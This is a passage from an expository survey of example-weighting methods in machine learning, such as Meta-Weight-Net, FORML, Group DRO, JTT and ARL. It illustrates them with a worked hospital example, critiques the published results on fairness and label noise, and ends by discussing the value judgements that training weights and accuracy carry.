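On CIFAR-10, learned weights beat Cui and colleagues' formula, which needs only the class counts, by just 0.02 points at an imbalance of 200 to 1 and never by more than 0.8. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, but the formula had no access to the reference images, and fine-tuning on them did about as well as Meta-Weight-Net at the two strongest levels of imbalance. In the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, the smallest class had two training images and ten reference images. Anyone with that many more trusted examples than training examples should probably just train on the trusted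 ones. The comparison also leaves out the easiest alternative, which is to train without weights and adjust the probabilities afterwards, as Autor and colleagues did.

Ren and colleagues' method did worse than training without weights in six of the twelve settings that Shu and colleagues tested. Its large advantage on handwritten digits evidently doesn't hold for harder images.

Learned weights helped far more with wrong labels than with class imbalance. When 60% of CIFAR-100's training labels were replaced at random, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy. Using 1,000 correctly labelled reference images, Ren and colleagues' method reached 48.2% and Meta-Weight-Net 58.8%. A hospital whose main problem is rare illness has less reason to learn weights than one whose records contain many mistakes.

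### Putting fairness in the outer problem

The outer problem can use a different loss from the inner one. In *FORML*, Yan, Seto and Apostoloff (2022) train the model on its usual loss but choose the weights to improve a fairness measure on the reference set. The algorithm keeps an adjustable number for each training example, updates it throughout training, and converts it into a positive weight. The hospital would need to record group membership only for the reference patients, which helps if it doesn't have this information for everyone.

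(Saxena, Tuzel and DeCoste's *Data Parameters*, from 2019, also gives every example its own trainable number, but uses no reference set. The method divides the model's scores for an example by that number and adjusts it to lower the training loss. If the true label's score is below the average of the scores, the number grows and the example has less effect on the model.)

Yan and colleagues tested FORML on the celebrity photographs, predicting whether annotators had labelled each person "attractive", with men and women as the groups. They averaged over five runs:

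| | Gap in true positive rates | Miss rate in the worse-served group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 24.9 points | 36.5% | 81.7% |
| Weights by group size | 23.4 points | 34.7% | 81.7% |
| FORML | 22.3 points | 31.1% | 81.6% |

The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the gaps and 1.8 for the miss rates, so FORML's smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a lower miss rate is somewhat stronger. Subtracting the gap gives the miss rate in the better-served group, which fell from about 11.6% to 8.8%, so FORML did not narrow the gap by raising that group's miss rate. But if both groups had fewer misses and accuracy stayed the same, false positives must have increased by about the same number. A lower threshold might have had much the same effect, and Yan and colleagues did not test one.

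FORML also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-recognised classes on CIFAR-10, with each class treated as a group. Averaged over 30 runs, the gap fell from 8.8 to 8.0 points, with standard errors below 0.15. The classes were equal in size, so FORML must have been responding to something other than class size.

Levelling down is still possible when the outer problem includes the gap between groups' losses. In the three-patient example, suppose group B has the higher loss and the hospital wants to reduce the difference between the groups. The gradient of B's loss minus A's is (−1, 1), and the dot products are −1, 2 and 2. Under Ren and colleagues' rule, patient 1 gets no weight and the others get half each. Learning from patient 1 would have helped both groups, but it would have helped A more. The step lowers B's loss by 2 and leaves A's unchanged. A step that minimised the average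 loss on a reference set with equal numbers from both groups would have closed the gap more slowly but left both groups better off, lowering B's loss by 2.14 and A's by 1.43.

Yan and colleagues also used the learned weights to decide which images to delete. They removed the 10% of CIFAR-100's training images with the lowest weighted losses over the course of training, then trained a new network on the rest with equal weights. The gap between classes fell from 46.0 to 43.8 points, while deleting images at random gave a gap of 46.8. The reference set was the 1,000 images that a network had forgotten least often during training, which were probably easy, typical examples. A hospital that did the same would be using its most typical patients to decide whose records to delete.

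### When the guidance runs out

Fixed weights fade in large networks, so learned weights might be expected to fade too. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this for very wide networks with two classes, some wrong labels and a small set of correct ones. Let rᵢ be the model's prediction for training example i minus its recorded label, let rⱼ be the same for reference example j, and let K measure how similarly the two examples affect the network. The weight of example i changes roughly in proportion to

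$$r_i \sum_{j} K(x_i, x_j)\, r_j$$

Training then goes through three phases. At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of wrongly labelled ones fall to 0. They stay there while the network learns the reference examples. But as the network gets them right, every rⱼ approaches zero and so does the sum. After that, small approximation errors determine the weights, and those of wrongly labelled examples can start to rise again.

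Meta-Weight-Net shows this effect. With half of CIFAR-10's labels wrong and 2,000 reference images, its accuracy peaked at 85.6% during training but fell to 74.5% by the end. Ordinary training reached 78.2% in the same study. Zhang and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples that resemble reference examples with the same label. This signal doesn't vanish when the network fits the reference set, and their method reached 87.0%.

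Their analysis also explains why Zhai and colleagues' theorems, which assume that every weight settles above zero, may not apply to learned weights. If some weights reach zero and stay there, the network never has to fit those examples, and the final model can differ. So in a network large enough to memorise its data, the weights have a lasting effect mainly by excluding some examples.

That is desirable if the excluded labels are wrong. But the proof assumes that examples with the same true label affect the network in similar ways and that examples with different labels affect it in opposite ways. Suppose ill people in group B have test results much like those of healthy people in group A, and the reference set contains nobody like them. Their records would then conflict with the reference set just as wrongly labelled records do, and the formula would push their weights towards zero even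 though the diagnoses are right. Zhang and colleagues did not study imbalance, so we can't tell from their work how often this happens.

### Doing without trusted labels

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, try to avoid the need for a trusted set. Their method has only three adjustable numbers, α, β and δ, and uses ordinary held-out records that may contain errors. If s is the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label and m is the highest probability it gives to any label, the weight is

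$$w = \sigma(\alpha s - m) + \sigma(m - \beta s) + e^{-(\delta s - m)^2/2}$$

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term is large for easy examples, the second for hard ones and the third for those in between. With the default starting values of 10, 2 and 6, a patient whose recorded label the model confidently agrees with (s = m = 0.95) gets a weight of 1.28. If the model confidently disagrees (s = 0.05, m = 0.95), the weight is 1.90. No one's weight ever falls to zero.

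LiLAW's gains are modest but fairly consistent. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.2% to 76.6% when half the labels were wrong, but made no difference when the labels were correct. On the clothing photographs, it reached 71.4%, compared with 69.2% for ordinary training. Meta-Weight-Net had reached 73.7% on the same data using 7,000 photographs whose labels people had checked, so trusted labels do seem to help.

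LiLAW barely responds to the quality of its held-out records. With 20% of the training labels wrong, it added 0.67 points of accuracy when all the held-out labels were correct and 0.59 when 90% of them were wrong. Moturu and colleagues see this as robustness, but it may also mean that the held-out records have little influence. Ren and colleagues ask how a training step would change the unweighted reference loss. LiLAW instead keeps the model fixed and adjusts α, β and δ to lower the weighted loss on the held-out records, which it can do simply by lowering the weights. Moturu and colleagues show that this always pushes α down and β up, and the records affect only how fast. A hospital that used LiLAW would depend less on its choice of reference patients, but mostly because the formula already determines how the weights change.

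### Who is in the reference set

Ren and colleagues acknowledge how much their method depends on this choice. They write that correcting a biased training set is "inherently ill-defined" without a proper definition of an unbiased test set. That definition was easy in their experiments, and in Shu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because the researchers had created the imbalance or the wrong labels themselves. They knew what the original data looked like and drew their reference images to match. The results show how well the methods reach a target known to be right, but they provide little evidence about what happens if the reference set leaves out some of the people who will use the hospital.

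The researcher or engineer who sets up the training usually picks the reference set. Yan and colleagues describe theirs as user-specified and say that it should represent the population in which fairness is wanted. For the hospital, this could mean its current patients, everyone in its area, or equal numbers from both groups. The three-patient example gives different weights for each of these. (Whether picking one of them amounts to stating a value judgement is a separate question.)

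On CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, Ren and colleagues found that using only 15 reference images for all ten classes lowered accuracy by only about two points, and that using more than 100 brought no further gain. That is encouraging if overall accuracy is the goal, but overall accuracy could hide what happens to a small group, which a small reference set may underrepresent by chance. If the hospital picks ten ill patients at random for its reference set, there is a 4% chance that none of them is from group B and about a 20% chance that at most one is. With 100 ill patients, usually between 18 and 36 would be from group B.

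A small reference set can also reduce accuracy when nothing needs correcting. When Shu and colleagues tested Ren and colleagues' method on the balanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ten reference images per class, it lost 3.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues had also seen a slight loss, which they attributed to the reference set being a biased sample of the full data.

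Adding patients to the reference set won't help if the hospital selects them in a biased way. Its best-confirmed diagnoses may come from the patients doctors examined most closely. If doctors screen group B less often, a reference set of confirmed cases will contain too few ill people from group B, and the learned weights and the model trained with them will reflect that shortage. Reviewing a random sample of records from each group would cost more but avoid this. The hospital could also train models with several reference sets, each chosen in a different reasonable way, and compare how many ill people each model misses in each group.

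In one experiment, Moturu and colleagues trained a model to recognise pain in the faces of older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia and lived in long-term care. The training data combined videos of real people with computer-generated faces. The researchers used LiLAW to set the weights and compared the results of using different held-out sets. The table gives the AUC for each group of people.

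| Training data | Held-out set used for the weights | With dementia | Without dementia | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces | None, equal weights | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.775 |
| Real and generated faces | None, equal weights | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.767 |
| Real and generated faces | Real faces | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.784 |
| Real and generated faces | Real and generated faces | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.786 |
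| Real faces and generated older faces | Real faces | 0.784 | 0.803 | 0.793 |

Adding generated faces to the held-out set changed the overall AUC by only 0.002, but raised it by 0.011 for people with dementia and lowered it by 0.007 for the others. These differences are small and could be partly due to chance. The last row shows the best overall result, which Moturu and colleagues report as a new record for these data. Compared with equal weights on real faces, the AUC rose by 0.040 for people without dementia and fell by 0.003 for people with dementia, who often can't say that they are in pain.

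## Weights that follow the model's errors

A reference set costs money, and somebody has to choose it. An older family of methods needs no reference set and gives more weight to the examples the model currently gets wrong. This is especially appealing to a hospital that never recorded which groups its patients belong to. If the model serves some patients badly, their losses will be high, so the method can help them without group labels. But it also gives more weight to patients whose recorded diagnosis is wrong, because their losses are high too.

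### Boosting and focal loss

AdaBoost, which dates from the 1990s, trains a series of simple models, each on data reweighted to stress the previous model's mistakes, and combines their votes. *AdaBoost*, a one-page summary from Northeastern University, gives the rule. All examples start with equal weights that add up to 1. If ε is the total weight of the examples the latest model got wrong, the algorithm multiplies each of their weights by √((1 − ε)/ε), divides every other weight by the same factor, and rescales the total to 1.

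Suppose the first model gets two out of ten patients wrong. Then ε is 0.2 and the factor is 2, so those two patients end up with weights of 0.25 each, compared with 0.0625 for each of the others. The examples that the latest model got wrong always end up with half the total weight. If the second model gets only one of the two wrong, that patient alone then has half the weight, and a third model that made only the same mistake would do no better than chance.

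This helps if the patient is hard to diagnose but does harm if the diagnosis on file is wrong. *Vote-boosting ensembles* (2016) calls the weights that AdaBoost gives to wrongly labelled examples "unduly high". *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains why using the margin. An example's margin is positive when the combined model classifies it correctly and negative when it doesn't, and is further from zero when the model is more confident. AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially as the margin becomes more negative, so an example with a margin of −5 counts 148 times as much as one with a margin of 0. Under LogitBoost, a milder version, it counts only about twice as much.

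Even LogitBoost has trouble with wrong labels. The 2009 paper reports a proof by Long and Servedio that random label errors are a problem for every boosting method with a convex loss. BrownBoost and RobustBoost instead use non-convex losses, which in effect ignore examples that the model keeps getting badly wrong. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, found that both did significantly better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on data with randomly corrupted labels. However, such a method could also ignore a correctly diagnosed patient who is unlike the rest.

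Focal loss applies a similar idea within a single model. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for finding objects in photographs, where a detector may check 100,000 places per image and nearly all of them are background. If p is the probability that the model gives to the true label, the loss is

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\ln p$$

The factor (1 − p)^γ weights an example less as the model improves on it. With 1,000 background places at p = 0.9 and one object at p = 0.1, ordinary cross-entropy gives the background a total loss of 105 and the object a loss of 2.3. With γ = 2, which worked best in Lin and colleagues' tests, the background's loss falls to 1.05 and the object's to 1.87, so the object now contributes more to the loss than all the background places combined. Their detector was more accurate than all earlier ones on a standard set of photographs.

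Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss plays the "opposite" role to robust losses, which statisticians use to reduce the influence of outliers.

### Protecting groups that nobody has recorded

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives more weight to high-loss examples to protect people the model serves badly. It addresses a problem with services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, so the next version has less data from them and works even worse for them.

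One simulation started with two groups of equal size and a model about equally accurate for both. Chance differences made one group slightly smaller, and ordinary training then favoured the larger one. After about 300 rounds, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly in most runs. An alternative training method kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

That alternative is a form of DRO. It assumes only that every group makes up at least some share α of the users. It considers every reweighting within a certain distance of the original data, and the distance is large enough that the worst case is at least as bad as the loss of any group of that size. In practice, training minimises the average of

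$$\big[\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\big]^2$$

where the threshold η is a setting. The gradient of this expression is 2(ℓᵢ − η)∇ℓᵢ for losses above η and zero for the rest. A person's weight is therefore proportional to the amount by which their loss exceeds the threshold, and everyone below it counts for nothing in that step. Chai and Wang later used the same kind of rule to divide weight within a group, but here it covers all users at once.

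Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on people using an autocomplete system. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English, and varied the mix. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with the help of one of the models and rated it. The researchers used the answers to estimate what would happen over several rounds of retraining. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. This is rare evidence about users rather than test scores, but the researchers assigned workers to a dialect whether or not they spoke it, and did not observe whether anyone kept using the system.

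They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or university admissions, because the people for whom the model's loss is highest may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Group DRO

A hospital that does know its patients' groups can target the worst-served group directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to minimise the highest average loss of any group. In their experiments, the groups are what we have been calling cells. Their algorithm, Group DRO, keeps a weight q_g for each cell and updates it at each step by exponentiated gradient ascent:

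$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q \ell_h}}$$

Here ℓ_g is the cell's current loss and η_q a step size. The model then takes its own training step using the new weights.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, with equal starting weights. A's loss stays at 0.3, B's stays at 0.5, and η_q is 0.1. One update multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e^0.02, or about 1.02. After 50 updates, B has 73% of the weight. Normally the extra weight would lower B's loss, and the weights would stop changing once the two losses were equal. But if the illness is harder to detect in group B, the losses may never become equal. B's share then keeps growing towards 100%, and the hospital accepts worse predictions for A in return for ever smaller improvements for B.

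Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ordinary training and with fixed weights that gave every cell equal influence. In recognising blond hair in the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst cell was 47.8% with ordinary training, 83.3% with fixed weights and 88.9% with Group DRO. On the bird photographs the figures were 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4%. Most of the improvement on both sets of photographs came from balancing the cells, which doesn't require following the losses. In a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), seemingly because they emphasised the rarest cell at the expense of the others, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

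Like fixed weights, Group DRO needs a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping when the network is large. Without either, its accuracy in the worst cell of the celebrity data was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training.

Small cells are also more prone to overfitting, so their training loss understates how badly the model will do on new people. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each cell's loss before comparing the losses, where n_g is the cell's size and C is a setting. With C = 2, the hospital would add 0.115 for ill patients in group B and 0.024 for healthy ones in group A. On the birds, the adjustment raised accuracy in the worst cell from 84.6% to 90.5%. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, still lists overfitting to small groups as a weakness of Group DRO, along with its need for a group label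 on every training example. Nguyen trains the network's features on one part of the data and its final layer on another, and reports that this compares favourably with Group DRO.

### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to get most of the benefit without those labels. JTT trains an ordinary model for a short time and makes a fixed list of the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a new model on the training set with each listed example repeated several times.

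They compared it with training on the worst fraction of losses, another form of DRO that needs no groups. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell. The last data set contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and its cells depend on which identities a comment mentions.

| | Ordinary training | Worst fraction of losses | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
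| Blond hair | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The table doesn't show that JTT also cut average accuracy on the celebrity photographs, from 95.6% to 88.0%. Blond men are about 0.9% of the images, so among 10,000 new photographs with the same mix, the model would get roughly 30 more blond men right but make about 760 more errors in total. Mistakes about hair colour harm nobody, but a hospital using JTT would need to know what the additional errors were.

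A simpler method can sometimes do as well. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels matched Group DRO on the toxic comments. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites other work in which dropping examples from large classes, or sampling the classes evenly, also helped the worst-performing groups.

JTT's list of errors is a very rough guide to which examples belong to the worst-served cell. In the bird data, the list included 87.5% of that cell's examples, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. In the celebrity photographs, they made up 9.4%. When Liu and colleagues replaced every bird on the list with a random one from the same cell, accuracy in the worst-served cell fell by only 0.7 points, so the number of examples from each cell mattered far more than which examples they were.

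Accuracy in the worst cell was higher when the list stayed fixed for longer. It was 88.6% when the list was recomputed every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% when it was recomputed every 10. This may explain why training on the worst fraction of losses helped so little. The examples that method targeted kept changing, and at times they included as few as 20% of those in the worst cell.

JTT also still needs some group labels to choose its settings. With settings chosen for average accuracy instead of worst-cell accuracy, its worst-cell accuracy on the blond-hair data was only 40.6%, lower than with ordinary training. On those data, 993 labelled validation images were enough to choose good settings, but somebody had to know beforehand to label gender.

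### Ten patients, one of them mislabelled

Suppose a training batch contains ten patients. One is an ill woman in group B, to whom the model assigns a 10% chance of illness. Another is an ill man who is mislabeled as healthy in his record, and the model assigns him a 92% chance. The model is roughly right about the other eight, of whom one is ill and seven are healthy.

If training targets the worst 20% of losses, these two patients count five times as much as usual and the other eight have zero weight in that step. The table compares these weights with those from other methods, and each row is scaled so that the average weight is 1. The DRO row uses a threshold of 0.4, and JTT repeats each error five times.

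| | Missed woman | Mislabelled man | Ill, given 60% | Healthy, given 30% | Each of six healthy, given 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.30 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| AdaBoost, after one round | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 4.12 | 4.30 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Worst 20% of losses | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DRO with a threshold | 4.60 | 5.14 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| JTT | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
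| Dropping the worst 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The method in the last row is a common way to handle wrong labels, and it removes the two patients whom the other methods emphasise. This stops the man's record from misleading the model, but it also stops the model from learning from the woman's. The other methods help the woman, but they also train the model to call people like the man healthy. In the worst-20% step, her record pushes the model's overall predicted risk up with a force of 0.90 and his pushes it down with a force of 0.92, so the two nearly cancel.

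No formula based on the loss alone can raise her weight and lower his, because his loss is higher than hers. Doing that takes other information. Meta-Weight-Net got it from a reference set, which is why its curve rose for rare classes and fell for wrong labels. A doctor could also provide it by rereading the two charts. If the doctor corrects the man's record, his loss drops to 0.08 and he is no longer among the worst. Methods that concentrate weight on a few people at least make it obvious whose records to check.

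Random mistakes in the records affect the rare label most. Suppose the hospital had wrongly recorded 1% of its 8,900 healthy patients, or 89 people, as ill. The earlier model would correctly call about 85 of them healthy, but each would look like a missed illness. With the 350 real misses included, these false ones would make up about a fifth of the total. Recording 1% of the ill as healthy would affect only 11 people.

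### Adversarially reweighted learning

Wrong labels can turn up anywhere in the data, whereas people for whom a model performs poorly often have something in common. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) use this difference in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. Their method, ARL, uses a second model to set the weights from only each person's features and label. It can give more weight to, say, ill people in a certain postcode, but it has trouble singling out one odd record among many ordinary ones.

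The two models play a game. The learner h, with parameters θ, tries to make the weighted loss small, and the adversary, with parameters φ, tries to make it large:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\;\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Without limits, the adversary could win by making every weight enormous. It therefore outputs a number f between 0 and 1 for each person, and a formula converts it into the weight:

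$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Suppose f is 0.9 for two of the ten patients and 0.1 for the others. The sum is 2.6, so the two get weights of 1 + 9/2.6 = 4.46 and the others 1.38. The average weight is always 2 and nobody's falls below 1, so everyone keeps at least half of the average influence. This makes ARL a compromise between the average and the worst case. (Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives a whole range of such compromises by limiting what an adversary may do.)

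The adversary's complexity can also be adjusted. A more flexible adversary can identify smaller groups of people, but it can also pick out individual outliers. On these fairly small data sets, a linear adversary worked best.

Like Hashimoto and colleagues, Lahoti and colleagues appeal to John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off. They used three data sets to predict which of 40,701 people in US census data earned more than $50,000, which of 27,479 law students passed the bar exam, and which of 7,215 defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended within two years. They removed race and sex from the data, chose all settings by overall AUC, and used the groups (Black and white men and women) only to score the results. The table shows averages over ten runs. DRO is Hashimoto and colleagues' method with its threshold chosen for the best overall AUC. The fixed weights are inversely proportional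 to the size of each cell, so they do use race and sex.

| AUC | Ordinary training | DRO | Fixed cell weights | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, everyone | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.907 |
| Income, worst group | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Income, smallest group | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Bar exam, everyone | 0.813 | 0.709 | 0.799 | 0.823 |
| Bar exam, worst group | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.784 | 0.798 |
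| Bar exam, smallest group | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.785 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, everyone | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.727 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS, worst group | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.678 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest group | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.785 |

The largest gain was for Black women in the income data, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942, although DRO and the fixed weights achieved most of that gain too. White men then had the lowest AUC in that data, at 0.881, up from 0.879 with ordinary training. On COMPAS, the worst group's AUC fell by 0.016. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as no notable difference, but it is twice the 0.008 gain from ARL for the worst group of law students.

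They suggest two reasons for the COMPAS result: the labels are known to be unreliable, and the features and label together are weak predictors of a defendant's group. A linear model predicted people's race correctly 90% of the time in the income data and 94% in the bar exam data, but only 61% in COMPAS. These figures are hard to interpret, because guessing "white" for everyone would also be right 90% of the time in a dataset that is 90% white.

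A group's AUC can also rise while the model still misses more of its positive cases than another group's at the threshold in use.

### Who got the high weights

Lahoti and colleagues found that the weights ARL learned on the income data formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. Since the average weight has to be 2, about a third of the people must have been in the upper cluster.

As intended, people whom the model misclassified had high weights. But so did everyone who earned more than $50,000, including those whom the model already classified correctly. These high earners make up 23% of the data, so they probably account for most of the upper cluster. Lahoti and colleagues call this an interesting side effect, because ARL detected and corrected the class imbalance without instructions. It is also an odd outcome for a method meant to help the worst-off, since it gave high earners, who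 are rare in these data but not necessarily disadvantaged, up to four times the influence of other people.

The weights also depended on base rates within a group. When the researchers changed the data so that only 10% of the women were high earners, those women got much higher weights than the other women. As that share rose, their weights fell and the other women's weights rose.

If all high earners had a weight of about 4 and everyone else a weight of about 1, the odds rule implies that the model would overestimate people's chances of a high income. A true 20% would become 50%, and the error would not show up in the AUC.

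To test the effect of wrong labels, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a random share of the training labels and measured AUC for women on clean test data. Both ARL and DRO got worse, performing about equally well until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's AUC fell much further. DRO was set up to protect any group making up at least 20% of the data, so the mislabeled examples could now form a protected group by themselves. ARL was more robust, but it still had no way to distinguish the model's errors from errors in the labels.

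A hospital without group labels could train with ARL, but it couldn't check whether the method had helped anyone, a further problem that Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gradients, outliers and coin flips

*FAIR* (Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues, 2020) also learns weights with an adversary, but it has a different purpose and uses group labels. One network sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each person, another predicts the label, and a third predicts the person's group. People get low weights if their features reveal their group but help little in predicting the label, and high weights if the reverse is true. Petrović and colleagues interpret the weights as a measure of how fair each record is. At the hospital, though, this method could give the least weight to the patients most recognisable as members of group B.

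Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, question whether examples with high losses should get high weights. They point out that an example can have a large loss but a gradient of zero, so that training on it teaches the model nothing. Their method uses Ren and colleagues' rule but replaces the reference set with the fraction α of training examples that have the highest losses. A person whose data has a modest loss can therefore get a large weight if training on it would help the people with the highest losses.

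But in the example with ten patients, the mislabelled man has one of the two highest losses, so his record would still help determine everyone's weight. Li and colleagues therefore add a version that uses the gradients to find and remove likely outliers. They report better results than earlier methods on standard fairness data, but removing outliers brings back the risk of discarding the records of correctly diagnosed patients who are unlike the rest.

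They also offer a way to choose α without recording anyone's group. Each patient flips a coin and reports their true group, A or B, if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "B" for heads and "A" for tails. No single answer reveals much, but if 35% of patients say "B", the true share of B is about 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 20%. The hospital can therefore estimate the size of its smallest group, which is the only group information this kind of DRO requires.

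### Text sources and annotators in language models

Group DRO has also been useful for language models, whose developers must decide how much text to include from sources such as encyclopedias, computer code and web pages. In 2023, Xie and colleagues published DoReMi, a method that treats each source as a group. They trained a small model with Group DRO, averaged the weights each source received during training, and used those averages as the mix for a model about 30 times larger. The larger model's average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mix.

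DoReMi partly avoided the problem of noise by weighting each source based on how much the model's loss on it exceeded that of a reference model trained earlier, rather than on the loss alone. Inherently unpredictable text, such as a list of random numbers, has a high loss under both models, so it gains little weight.

The same mechanism can determine how much different people's opinions count. Developers fine-tune language models on annotators' judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), Ramesh and colleagues gave more weight to whichever group's preferences the model currently fitted worst.

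Suppose 80% of annotators prefer short answers, the other 20% prefer long ones, and the model learns a single probability that the short answer is better. Ordinary training gives 80%. Group DRO makes the two groups' losses equal, which happens at 50%, so each annotator in the smaller group counts four times as much as one in the larger group. The result depends on how the groups are defined, not on their size, so if the smaller group were 1% of annotators, the probability would still be 50% and each of them would count 99 times as much.

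Careless annotators could do even more damage. If the smaller group answers at random, its loss is at least as high as the larger group's whenever the model favours short answers, so Group DRO again ends at a probability of 50%. The model has learned nothing from the 80% who answered sincerely. Subtracting the lowest loss each group could reach, which is close to what DoReMi does, would bring the probability back up to 80%.

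There is little evidence about how these weighting methods affect people. DoReMi's results are for tasks and sources of text, not for groups of readers or writers. Ramesh and colleagues tested survey answers from different countries and reported better results for the groups the model did worst on, but they measured how well the model matched each country's recorded opinions, not whether it served people there better.

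## What it means for a person to count more

Group DRO can make one annotator count 99 times as much as another. This ratio follows from the group sizes and a rule about losses, not from anyone's decision that the first annotator's opinion is worth that much. Whether someone should have decided the ratio is a question about values.

Giving a person's record more weight in training rarely benefits that person and mostly helps others like them. The hospital's records describe past patients, most of whom already know whether they were ill. A larger weight on one record makes future errors less likely for similar patients, but usually more likely for patients who are different.

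### An argument about unstated values

The concern about learned weights can be put in four steps:

1. Example weights affect which errors a model makes, and so who suffers from them.
2. Choosing between two sets of errors requires a judgement about how much each person's harm matters.
3. If an optimisation sets the weights, it settles the choice without anyone making that judgement.
4. The model may therefore favour some people too much and others too little, and nobody will have said who they are or why.

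The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues support the first step, since reweighing narrowed the gap in miss rates partly by causing more missed cases in the group where the condition was more common.

Several researchers have made parts of this argument about policies, classifiers and fairness criteria rather than learned example weights, but much of their reasoning carries over. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, observe that governments and universities don't always explain whom they choose to help or admit. Some people may get priority because they would benefit most, and others because the decision-maker favours them. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write that computer scientists "have been unwittingly cast as partial social planners". In economics, a social planner is whoever decides how to share benefits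 across a society. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, links fairness criteria to philosophical theories to show the value choices implicit in technical choices.

Judging that a model favours someone too much requires a standard. This could be the correct theory of justice, if there is one, or, more modestly, what the hospital itself would accept after seeing who gains and who loses. By the second standard, a model can favour someone too much even if nobody agrees about justice. The hospital may be using a model whose trade-offs it would reject if it saw them, and it is unlikely to notice if nobody wrote down which trade-offs it wanted.

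### What accuracy assumes

Leaving the weights alone and maximising accuracy doesn't avoid the problem. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, compare accuracy with a formula that economists use to add up social welfare:

$$\text{welfare} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\,u(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here u is the benefit that a person with features x and label y gets from the model's decisions, and the welfare weight w is how much importance the planner gives that benefit. If everyone has a welfare weight of 1, and the benefit is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, welfare is the same as accuracy. An engineer who maximises accuracy is therefore distributing correct predictions in a way that gives everyone's benefit equal weight. Rosenfeld and Xu regard correct predictions as a scarce resource when a model can't be right about everyone.

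Accuracy rests on the assumptions that everyone has a welfare weight w of 1 and that everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction. The first is at least a respectable moral position, but the second is a factual claim, and it is false in a hospital, where finding an illness usually does far more good than reassuring someone healthy. Rosenfeld and Xu therefore also consider letting the benefit of a correct prediction, v, differ between people. If the records are representative, each person's training weight should then be v times w. For example, if a late diagnosis does twice as much harm in group B, ill patients there should get twice the training weight even if the hospital cares about everyone equally.

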